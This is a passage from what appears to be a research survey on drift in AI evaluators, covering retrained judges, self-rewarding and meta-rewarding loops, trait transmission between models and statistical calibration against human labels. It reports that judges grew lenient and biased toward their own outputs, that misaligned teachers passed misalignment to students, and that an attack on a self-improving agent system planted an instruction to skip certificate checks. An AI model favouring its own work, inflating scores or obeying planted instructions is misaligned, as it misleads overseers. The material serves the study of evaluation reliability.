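| None | 30.8 / 27.8 | 33.8 / 29.1 | 40.8 / 38.0 |
| Weaker answers | 39.4 / 33.9 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 68.6 / 65.4 |
| Weaker, then stronger | 40.1 / 37.2 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 66.1 |
| Stronger answers | 39.6 / 40.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 66.3 / 69.7 |

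The third row matters to anyone who maintains an evaluator, because updating an old judge takes fewer resources than training a new one. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fresh judge's advantage largely disappears once the old judge has had some training on newer answers. But in their accuracy figures, the fresh judge still leads the updated one by about 4 points for all three base models. The near-zero values behind their conclusion match the updated judge's gain over the old judge, not the fresh judge's remaining lead. The updated Ministral judge did no better on the stronger answers than before, and the gap between its two scores shrank only because it got worse on the weaker ones. It had just one pass through the new data, though, and longer training might have helped.

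New questions reduced evaluators' accuracy slightly more than new models did. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to familiar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. An anchor set that reuses questions from an evaluator's training would therefore make the evaluator look more accurate than it is.

These effects vary by subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the old judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on the stronger models' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. With about 2,500 pairs in each test, sampling error alone could produce the smallest of those losses.

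Singh and colleagues examined whether the judges were correct, but not whether their mistakes favoured any particular kind of behaviour. Their results therefore show evaluator drift caused by a change in the cases, but can't show value drift. They could measure the decline because every question had a known answer, which questions judged against a rubric for honesty or harm rarely have.

### A rubric that follows the model

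As a model improves, its answers to the same prompt become more alike. A fixed rubric for clarity and relevance will then pass all of them, so their scores give training no way to improve the model further. Moving a small amount of probability from answer B to answer A raises the expected score by that amount times the difference between their scores, which is zero when the scores are equal.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, describes a system that writes a new rubric for every set of answers. A generator model reads the prompt and eight answers from the model in training, then writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A second, frozen model checks every answer against every criterion. An answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

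The generator learns from two rewards. One favours criteria that tell the answers apart:

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p_m (1 - p_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $p_m$ is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion contributes the most when half the answers meet it, and nothing when all or none of them do. "Supports its claims" and "doesn't support its claims" earn the same reward, because reversing the verdicts only swaps $p_m$ and $1 - p_m$. A generator trained on this reward alone could therefore learn to separate good answers from bad ones well but favour the bad ones.

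To prevent this, the other reward uses prompts for which seven answers already have a fixed ranking. The generator writes its criteria without seeing those seven answers, and the criteria must then rank them in the right order. If $S_i$ is the score of the answer ranked $i$th, the reward is

$$R_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\log \sigma(S_i - S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reward rises when better answers score higher than worse ones, and it gives most weight to close comparisons near the top of the ranking. The generator trains on these rankings, so they are not an anchor set in the sense of an independent test.

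The researchers tested whether a generator becomes less effective as the model it trains changes. They started with two copies of Qwen3-8B, one as the generator and one as the model to be trained. They trained the generator on the model's answers and then used it to train the model. In the next round, they trained the model further with either the same generator or one updated on the model's new answers. The updated generator gave better results on all four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, though the old one still helped.

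The updated generator had also had more training, which weakens this comparison. To partly control for this, the researchers gave the first generator extra training on the original model's answers instead of the new ones. The resulting evaluator was weaker than the updated one, and on some tests it was worse than before the extra training. So the benefit came at least partly from training on the current model's answers. This agrees with the retraining gains that Singh and colleagues measured, although here too the tests measured the quality of answers, not values.

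The researchers also tried removing the fixed rankings. Average accuracy on six sets of preference judgments fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%, whereas removing the reward for telling answers apart cut it to 52.7%. Fixed references may still matter, though. The generator trained against a single version of the model, and it began with a pretrained model's ability to tell good answers from bad. The remaining reward has no preferred direction, so it wouldn't necessarily destroy that ability in one round. The test was too short to show whether the generator would lose it over many rounds.

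Tencent has since put a model trained in this way into WeChat Search, where it writes all the AI answers, handling tens of millions of requests a day. Users searched more and stayed longer than with the previous model. This is weak evidence that the evaluator is sound, because people may also stay longer for answers that flatter them. The researchers warn that the generator and the frozen checker may have biases that repeated optimisation can amplify.

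### A model that rewards itself

In DynamicRubric, the model in training and its evaluator have separate weights. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had already tried a more closed arrangement, in which a single model both writes the answers and scores them. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written these judgments, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then went as follows:

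1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times out of 5, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a training pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, and another round begins with new prompts.

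The researchers did this twice, producing three versions of the model. They tested each version's judgment on human rankings kept out of training, in effect an anchor set. Given two answers, the first version agreed with people about which was better 78.7% of the time, the second 80.4% and the third 81.7%. Two rounds of self-reward therefore did no visible harm to the model's judgment and may have improved it slightly.

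Most of the model's skill as a judge came from people, though. A version trained without the 1,630 judging examples agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds raised it by another 3. Among answers the model gave a perfect 5, the share that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3% in the first of those rounds, then fell to 43.2% in the second.

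Over the same period, the average length of the model's answers more than doubled. Yuan and colleagues note that length and estimated quality are correlated, and that longer answers may explain part of the improvement on their other tests. In one of these tests, judged by GPT-4, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Their human rankings could not show whether the model was overrating length, because they covered answers written by people rather than the increasingly long ones the model was rewarding. A judge could keep agreeing with people on the old answers while overrating length in the new ones.

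The self-rewarding loop also used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when each round of training should stop. Yuan and colleagues did not test safety, and they describe their results as preliminary. The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that a model can judge its own helpfulness for two rounds without losing its agreement with people on familiar material.

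### Judging the judgments

*Self-rewarding* training improves the answers directly but the judging only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta, addressed this by adding a third role, in which the model judges its own judgments. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to a prompt and judges each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, it compares its judgments two at a time and chooses the more accurate one. A rating system like the one used in chess ranks the judgments from these choices, and the best and worst become a training pair for the judge. The researchers ran four rounds and trained the judge in the first two.

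They also ran the plain self-rewarding loop on the same starting model, which makes the paper a partial replication of the earlier work. They compared each version's judgments with GPT-4's on 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 preferred the same answer whichever order they were shown in. The table shows the percentage agreement, with ties counting as half.

| | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
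|---|---:|---:|
| Before the first round | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| After round 1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| After round 2 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| After round 3 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| After round 4 | 53.0 | 57.4 |

The self-rewarding column does not show the steady improvement that Yuan and colleagues found. The original Llama model scored 56.0% before any training as a judge, higher than the self-rewarding model after four rounds. Meta-rewarding did better, but with so few pairs each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the table doesn't establish much of a trend for either method. The replication also used a much smaller model and an AI reference. In a comparison with human rankings, the meta-rewarding judge's agreement with people improved at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the model's own answers had become too different from the ones people had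 ranked.

The clearest evidence of drift comes from how the model compared judgments. When two judgments of the same answer gave different scores, the model initially preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 97.7% of the time. Its own scores rose accordingly. The average for answers from the original Llama model went from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Those answers came from the same unchanged model, so the evaluator must have changed.

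The judge probably becomes more generous because its mild preference for generous judgments puts more of them among the winning examples it is trained on. The same weights also choose between judgments, so this training would strengthen the preference too, without targeting it directly. A bias toward whichever judgment came first grew in the same way. When two judgments gave the same score, the model chose the first one 47.8% of the time at the start and 87.8% after one round.

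A judge that adds half a point to every score would still rank answers correctly, and this kind of general leniency is not value drift by the definition used here. But the scale ends at 5, so rising scores bunch together near the top, and the judge becomes less able to tell good answers from very good ones. The model partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75, although its instructions allowed only whole numbers.

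Length bias had a different history because the researchers expected it. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, their rule treats every answer that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

as equally good, and picks the shortest of them as the winner. It picks the loser in the opposite way, as the longest answer near the bottom. With $\rho$ at 0.4 in the final round, the average length stayed close to 2,000 characters, whereas with $\rho$ at zero it rose to 2,212. A rule that people wrote in advance thus contained a bias they knew about. They had no such rule for generosity, and found that bias only when they examined the scores.

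Meanwhile, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for plain self-rewarding. A developer who watched only that number would have seen improvement in all four rounds and no reason to inspect the judge. The convergence guarantee for self-rewarding training wouldn't have helped either, because it concerns a model's consistency, not its accuracy.

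### Writing and judging with the same weights

The problem with meta-rewarding was that a model's own judgments fed back into its training. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) removed that source of error and still found drift. They used unit tests to decide whether a program worked, so a biased judge could not give undeserved rewards.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and 311 short programming problems. In the basic version, the model writes four to eight programs for each problem, tests score them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the programs that score above the average for that problem. The extended version reuses those programs in further exercises, in which the model picks the working program from a pair or repairs a failing one after reading its error message. The exercises and the ordinary training both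 adjust the same *adapter*, a small set of added weights that makes up about 1% of the model.

After five rounds, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0024 for the basic version and 0.0822 for the extended one, about 34 times as much. The extended version diverged more even though it had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems not used in training, the basic version solved 79.6% at the first attempt, the same as the original model, and the extended version solved 77.1%. Meanwhile, the extended version's pass rate on its training problems rose from 59.3% in the first round to 69.6% in the sixth.

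Pu and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which the scores a system used to accept its own updates rose while its correctness on outside tests fell. An internal score can therefore be misleading even when a good external test is available.

In an earlier trial of three rounds, Batjargal and Tomuro used weaker safeguards against drift, yet the KL divergence reached just 0.0136 and the model showed almost no loss on HumanEval. Someone who had stopped there would reasonably have thought the problem solved. The extended version had stronger safeguards and a KL divergence of only 0.0003 after the first round, but over five rounds the model moved about six times as far as in the earlier trial.

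It is less clear how much of this comes from judging. The exercise of choosing between two programs had only a twentieth of the weight of the repair exercise, so repair probably caused most of the change. The difference on HumanEval is about four problems, and each version ran only once, so Batjargal and Tomuro claim no statistical significance for it. The experiment measured code quality, not values. It does show that training on extra tasks can move shared model weights far from where they began, even when every reward is accurate. DynamicRubric avoids that risk by training its generator and its model as separate copies.

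### What passes to a successor

When one network plays every role, the next evaluator inherits the previous one's weights and tendencies. A successor can also be a separate model that receives only text or labels from the old evaluator. Developers can check this material for unwanted traits, but checking may not keep those traits out of the successor.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that checking training data isn't always enough to stop one model from passing its traits to another. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. A student built on GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Misaligned teachers passed on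 misalignment through numbers in the same way, so the experiment measured something close to values. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

However, the trait did not pass between models with different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about networks that start from the same weights. If the teacher has moved a small step from that starting point, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student in a similar direction, whatever inputs are used. The outputs carry information about the teacher's weights that only a closely related network can absorb. This suggests that using a different base model for the next evaluator is a better precaution than reading through the training data.

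It is unclear how far this applies to evaluators. The student models in the language-model experiments learned from text, while an evaluator often gives only a score or a choice between two answers, which carries much less information per example. An evaluator that writes explanations for its successor to imitate is closer to the tested case. Singh and colleagues trained their judges on explanations from GPT-4o, but the judges came from other model families, so the condition for subliminal learning was not met.

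A model's training data can also affect the verdict it later receives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained student models on text from one language model, then had the students judged by that same model, a descendant of it, or another model in its family. Judges tended to favour students trained on text from themselves or a related model. The bias was strong when the students had learned by imitating the text directly and much weaker when they had learned from preference pairs. It is harder to notice than ordinary self-preference because the judge is scoring another model's output, and that model may have an entirely different name.

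Ordinary self-preference has been easier to measure. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those written by people and other models more often than chance. Fine-tuning models to recognize their own work better increased their preference for it roughly in proportion. A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer really is better, so separating bias from accurate judgment requires an independent measure of quality.

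Researchers who build evaluators now take precautions against models favoring their own family's style. Singh and colleagues never train a judge on answers from its own base model. DynamicRubric repeated its evaluator tests with a Llama model checking the answers instead of a Qwen model, and the trained generator still outperformed the untrained ones, so the result is unlikely to have depended on this bias.

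Together, these findings suggest how value drift could happen. A model trained on an evaluator's output picks up some of that evaluator's tendencies, the evaluator rates the model a little too highly, and developers choose the model as the next evaluator. Each experiment tests one step of this process, and none follows it through several generations. The size of the overall effect is therefore unknown, and it could be small if developers regularly change model families.

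Models can also pass on traits through written instructions. Pu and colleagues describe an attack on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The attackers planted benchmark tasks that used untrustworthy security certificates. In response, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction, wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, and continued to do so after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction was in plain text, so anyone who compared successive versions could have found it.

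## Calibrating an evaluator against human labels

Few alignment evaluations have unit tests or answer keys, so developers usually need human labels to calibrate an evaluator. They can then use the evaluator's error rates on the labelled cases to correct its results on the others. If they label a new sample in every round, they can also see whether the error rates have changed.

### From a sample to error rates

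A round of calibration starts with a random sample of the transcripts the evaluator has just scored. Reviewers apply the rubric to the sample without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, because a plausible verdict may sway them. Suppose an evaluator catches 80 of 100 violations. If reviewers see its verdicts and accept half of its 20 misses, their labels will contain only 90 violations, and its measured sensitivity will be 80/90, or 89%, instead of 80%.

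Developers then count how often the two sets of verdicts agree. *DART* (2026) used DeepSeek-Chat to detect cases in which a model's explanations had become more harmful, and two annotators judged the same 200 cases. DeepSeek-Chat flagged 82 of the 102 cases that the annotators considered harmful (80.4% sensitivity) and passed 83 of the other 98 (84.7% specificity).

About half the cases in that sample were harmful, and 84.5% of the judge's flags were right. If only 1% of transcripts contained violations, the judge would flag about 16% of them all at the same error rates, and only one flag in twenty would be right. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common violations are, so they apply to other transcripts better than the share of flags that are right.

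Sensitivity can still depend on which types of violation are common. Evaluator B, which missed all the harmful flattery in the earlier example but caught every other violation, had a sensitivity of 50% because flattery made up half the violations. If flattery grew to three quarters of them, B's sensitivity would fall to 25% even though B had not changed. Its error rate for each type of violation would stay the same, so developers should measure those rates separately.

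Developers have to repeat the calibration because the evaluator or the cases may have changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends re-running a fixed, labelled set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or output settings change, and about once a quarter in long studies. Developers also need fresh samples, because a fixed set can't show how the evaluator performs on new kinds of cases. The labellers' standards may also change between rounds, which would look like evaluator drift.

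### Correcting the reported rate

Let $v$ be the true share of violations, $f$ the share of transcripts that the evaluator flags, and $Se$ and $Sp$ its sensitivity and specificity. Its flags consist of the violations it catches and the acceptable cases it wrongly flags:

$$f = Se\,v + (1 - Sp)(1 - v)$$

Collecting the terms in $v$ gives $f = (Se + Sp - 1)\,v + (1 - Sp)$, and therefore

$$v = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

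Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The formula's denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags violations and acceptable cases at the same rate. At 0 the formula divides by zero and the flags carry no information about the true rate, so no correction could recover the amount of flattery from evaluator B's verdicts.

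Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of transcripts. The corrected violation rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. The raw rate is too high because false alarms outnumber misses. With these error rates, the two are equal only if 20% of transcripts are violations.

Now suppose a new version of the evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.60, while its specificity and the evaluated model's behaviour stay the same. It flags 0.60 × 9.3% + 0.05 × 90.7%, or 10.1%, of transcripts. A developer who applies the old correction gets (0.101 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 6.8%, and concludes that violations have fallen by more than a quarter from 9.3%. A significance test would support this conclusion, because with 10,000 transcripts per round, the fall in the flag rate from 12% to 10.1% is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be due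 to chance. But the test assumes that the evaluator hasn't changed.

Small changes in specificity matter even more when most transcripts are acceptable. If specificity had fallen from 0.95 to 0.93 instead, the old correction would have given 11.7%, and the model would have seemed to get worse.

The corrected rate also inherits uncertainty from the labels. If people have labelled $m_V$ violations and $m_A$ acceptable cases, and the evaluator has scored $n$ transcripts, the variance is approximately

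$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-v)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_A} + v^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_V}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

With 10,000 scored transcripts and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval around 9.3% extends about 5.3 points either way. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore propose labelling a small pilot sample before deciding how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, labelling 160 acceptable cases and 40 violations would narrow the interval to about 4.4 points either way. But that split would make drift that lowers sensitivity harder to detect, because only labelled violations provide evidence about sensitivity.

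Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, whereas the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. They also asked when the correction is worth using, since developers could instead label a random sample of transcripts and report the average. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, then by their formula the corrected evaluator is the better choice only for true rates between about 6% and 94%. Many kinds of serious misalignment are presumably much rarer than that, and for them the same number of human labels gives a more precise estimate without the evaluator.

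### Error rates borrowed from another model

The correction assumes that the evaluator's error rates on violations and on acceptable cases are the same for the new cases as for the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that, under this assumption, it stays unbiased even if violations become more or less common. Calibrating an evaluator on one model's outputs and reusing the results for the next model can introduce bias, because the error rates may differ on the new model's outputs.

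Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the shortcut of correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval far from the true difference. The judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

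Shared calibration also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J separately for each evaluated model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval, and weakening the claim when J is low or the difference is large. The interval must include zero for calibration to be shared, but that alone does not justify sharing it.

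Fiedler compared two models at a single point in time, but the same problem arises when a model replaces its predecessor. Singh and colleagues found that unchanged judges made more mistakes on stronger models' answers. So an evaluator may need recalibrating when the evaluated model changes, even if the evaluator itself has not.

### Combining many scores with few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't require the evaluator's error rates to stay the same from round to round. It starts from the average of a small set of human labels and uses the evaluator's many scores to make that average more precise. Let $\bar h$ be the share of labelled transcripts that people call violations, $f_{\text{lab}}$ the share of those same transcripts that the evaluator flags, and $f_{\text{all}}$ the share it flags overall. The estimate is

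$$\hat v = \bar h + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{lab}})$$

In the original method $\lambda$ is 1. A refinement named PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the variance smallest.

Suppose people label 400 of 10,000 transcripts and find 36 violations, or 9%. The evaluator flags 12.5% of those 400 transcripts but only 12% of all 10,000. The labelled sample therefore probably has a slightly higher violation rate than the full set, and the estimate should be a little below 9%. The estimate is 8.5% with $\lambda$ at 1 and 8.7% with $\lambda$ at 0.6, which is about the best value for the evaluator in the running example.

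For that evaluator, with 9.3% violations and plenty of unlabelled transcripts, PPI++ makes 400 human labels about as informative as 730 alone. The gain shrinks quickly as violations become rarer. At 1%, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.14 and the variance falls by only a tenth. The original PPI would have about five times the variance of the human labels alone, because the evaluator's flags would be mostly false alarms. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if the judge is no more capable than the evaluated model, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

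Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs the labelled transcripts to be a random sample of the transcripts the estimate covers, or at least a sample with known selection probabilities. The labels must be correct, and developers must not have tuned the evaluator on the labelled cases. Most versions also assume that earlier labels did not influence which cases were labelled next, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that drop this assumption.

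If the labels come from an earlier round in which violations were more common, PPI is biased, but the error-rate correction isn't as long as the evaluator's error rates have held steady. With fresh labels, PPI is safer because it compares human labels with the evaluator's verdicts on the current transcripts. Drift then widens the interval by making the evaluator less useful, but doesn't bias the estimate. In the running example, the estimate would stay near 9.3% after sensitivity fell to 0.60. Fiedler adds that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the error-rate correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

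### How many labels it takes to detect drift

A good estimate of the violation rate still leaves open whether the evaluator has changed. To test this, developers can compare its performance in two rounds, $p_1$ and $p_2$, using a new labelled sample each time. The number of labels needed per round is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size.

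Detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 85% requires about 680 labels per round. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% requires about 290 labeled transcripts per round, all of them true violations. If 1% of transcripts are violations, reviewers would have to read about 29,000 random transcripts per round to find that many. A fall from 80% to 60%, like the one in the running example, requires only about 80 violations, or about 8,000 transcripts at the same rate.

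The evaluated model's behaviour is just as hard to measure when problems are rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and repeated replies to a handful of questions are not independent. The paper's scorer added little noise, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the scorer.

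Testing in every round also produces false alarms. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, an evaluator that never changes has a 46% chance of triggering at least one alarm. To reduce these, developers can use a stricter threshold, which needs more labels, or a sequential test designed for repeated checking, as *Who Drifted* does.

**Re-scoring the same cases.** Developers can save most of the labels by having both versions of the evaluator score the same labelled cases. Cases on which the versions agree then cancel out. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the cases and their accuracy differs by $\delta$, the required number of cases is roughly

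$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose the new version gets 7% of all cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects the old one's errors in another 2%. Then $d$ is 0.09, and 275 labelled cases are enough to detect the five-point fall in agreement. For sensitivity, suppose that out of all violations, the new version misses 12% that the old one caught and catches 2% that the old one missed.

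| Change to detect | New sample each round | Both versions on the same cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement from 90% to 85% | 680 labels per round | 275 labels in total |
| Sensitivity from 80% to 70% | 290 violations per round | 100 violations in total |

Developers don't need to rerun the old version if they have kept its verdicts. But comparing those verdicts with the current version's shows only how the evaluator has changed on those cases, so it would miss a decline caused by unfamiliar new ones.

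The way developers collected the cases can also bias the comparison against a new evaluator. If reviewers looked for violations only among the outputs the old evaluator had flagged, the set contains only violations it caught. A successor can then at best match the old evaluator on these violations, even if it would catch others that the old one missed, because the set doesn't include them.

Targeted sampling also saves labels, by having reviewers read a larger share of the transcripts likely to contain violations. Suppose an evaluator with the same error rates as before checks 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 of which contain violations. It flags 5,750 transcripts, including 800 with violations, and passes 94,250, including the other 200. If reviewers read one in five of the flagged transcripts and one in fifty of the passed ones, about 3,000 in all, they would expect to find 160 violations among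 the flagged transcripts and 4 among the passed ones. A random sample of that size would contain about 30.

The raw counts would give the evaluator a sensitivity of 160/164, or 98%. To correct for the sampling, developers weight each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. The 160 flagged cases count 5 times each and the 4 passed cases count 50 times each, so the estimate is 800 / (800 + 200), or 80%. Every transcript must have had a known, nonzero chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for a group that reviewers never sampled.

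The estimate of what the evaluator missed still depends on those four cases, and finding two more or two fewer by chance would move the estimated sensitivity to 73% or 89%. A second evaluator can help by flagging suspicious transcripts among those the first one passed. If 150 of the 200 missed violations were among 5,000 flagged transcripts, reading one in five of those transcripts would turn up about 30. This doesn't help find violations that both evaluators miss.

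### Inconsistent, or at odds with people

An evaluator may agree poorly with people because its scores change when someone makes trivial edits to its prompt, or because it consistently applies a standard that people don't share. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish these causes with a statistical method used in educational testing to help separate students' ability from the properties of the questions.

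They give an evaluator the same cases under four versions of its prompt, namely the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model assumes that each case $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, which is the same under every version. The probability that the evaluator gives it a score of at least $k$ under version $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

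Here $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or higher becomes more likely than not, and $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. Since the quality can't change with the wording, any effect of a typing error has to appear in $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

Two measures from this model can be computed without human labels. *Prompt consistency* measures how much the spread of estimated quality among cases with the same score changes between prompt versions. It is the standard deviation of that spread across versions divided by its mean, and should be at most 0.10. *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variation in estimated quality that comes from real differences between cases rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and should be at least 0.70.

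None of the seven models tested met both thresholds on every criterion, and the two measures often disagreed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the factual consistency of summaries, its prompt consistency was good (0.07) but its reliability was only 0.55. Its ratings were stable across prompts but poor at telling the summaries apart. When it rated images, its reliability was above 0.9 but its prompt consistency was 1.0 or worse on every criterion. It could rank images well under any one prompt, but it used the scale differently when the wording changed.

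Evaluators should pass these checks before developers compare them with people. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, nearly all the evaluators' estimates of quality varied more between cases than people's did. For text, the estimates generally rose with human scores but at a different rate. Choi and colleagues call this a calibration mismatch, which rescaling might partly fix. For images, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose, and their correlation with human scores was close to zero. They call this a validity gap, which rescaling can't fix because the evaluators seem to have measured something other than what people meant by quality.

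If a new evaluator is as consistent as the old one but its relation to human scores has changed, a change in its standard is the more likely explanation. One measure Choi and colleagues use for closeness to people, the distance between two distributions of estimated quality, could miss this change. If the evaluator swapped the estimates of equal numbers of flattering and blunt replies, its distribution would stay the same, and so would the distance. They found the problem with images by looking at how estimates varied with human scores. For future work, they suggest testing whether cases of equal quality get different scores because of their group, which would be closer to a test for value drift.

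The remedies Choi and colleagues propose address consistency. Their conference slides report that, for ratings of conversations, a more detailed rubric with step-by-step reasoning improved Llama 4 Maverick's average prompt consistency from 0.25 to 0.06 (lower is better). The same change worsened GPT-4o-mini's from 0.16 to 0.33. A prompt that improves one evaluator's consistency may therefore reduce it when another model takes over.

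### Panels and shared errors

Developers can also combine the verdicts of several evaluators. If three evaluators each err on 10% of cases, independently of each other, the majority verdict is wrong on 2.8% of cases, and all three are wrong on only 0.1%. But suppose half of each evaluator's errors come from one shared bias, such as a bias toward flattery. The evaluators make those errors on the same cases, so all three are wrong on at least 5% of cases. Almost 6% of their unanimous verdicts are then wrong, compared with about 0.14% if their errors were independent.

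The *effective* number of evaluators gives a rough measure of this overlap. For $n$ evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

However many evaluators join the panel, this number can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$ unless the newcomers lower the average correlation.

Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best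 member 71.8%, and on a second dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Some items are ambiguous even to people, but Kohli attributes only a small part of the shortfall to shared difficulty.

More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a general benchmark. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs about safety, their average accuracy was only 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge. Using models from different companies did not help much, since they shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

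Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges on the general benchmark from 1.9 to 3.8. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel had the highest majority accuracy of the panels tested, but that was only 71%. On the general benchmark, the three frontier judges alone did slightly better than the mixed panel.

Shared errors also distort significance tests. If ten judges each label 100 cases, the resulting 1,000 votes are not all independent. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found one system significantly better, while a test that counted each case once did not.

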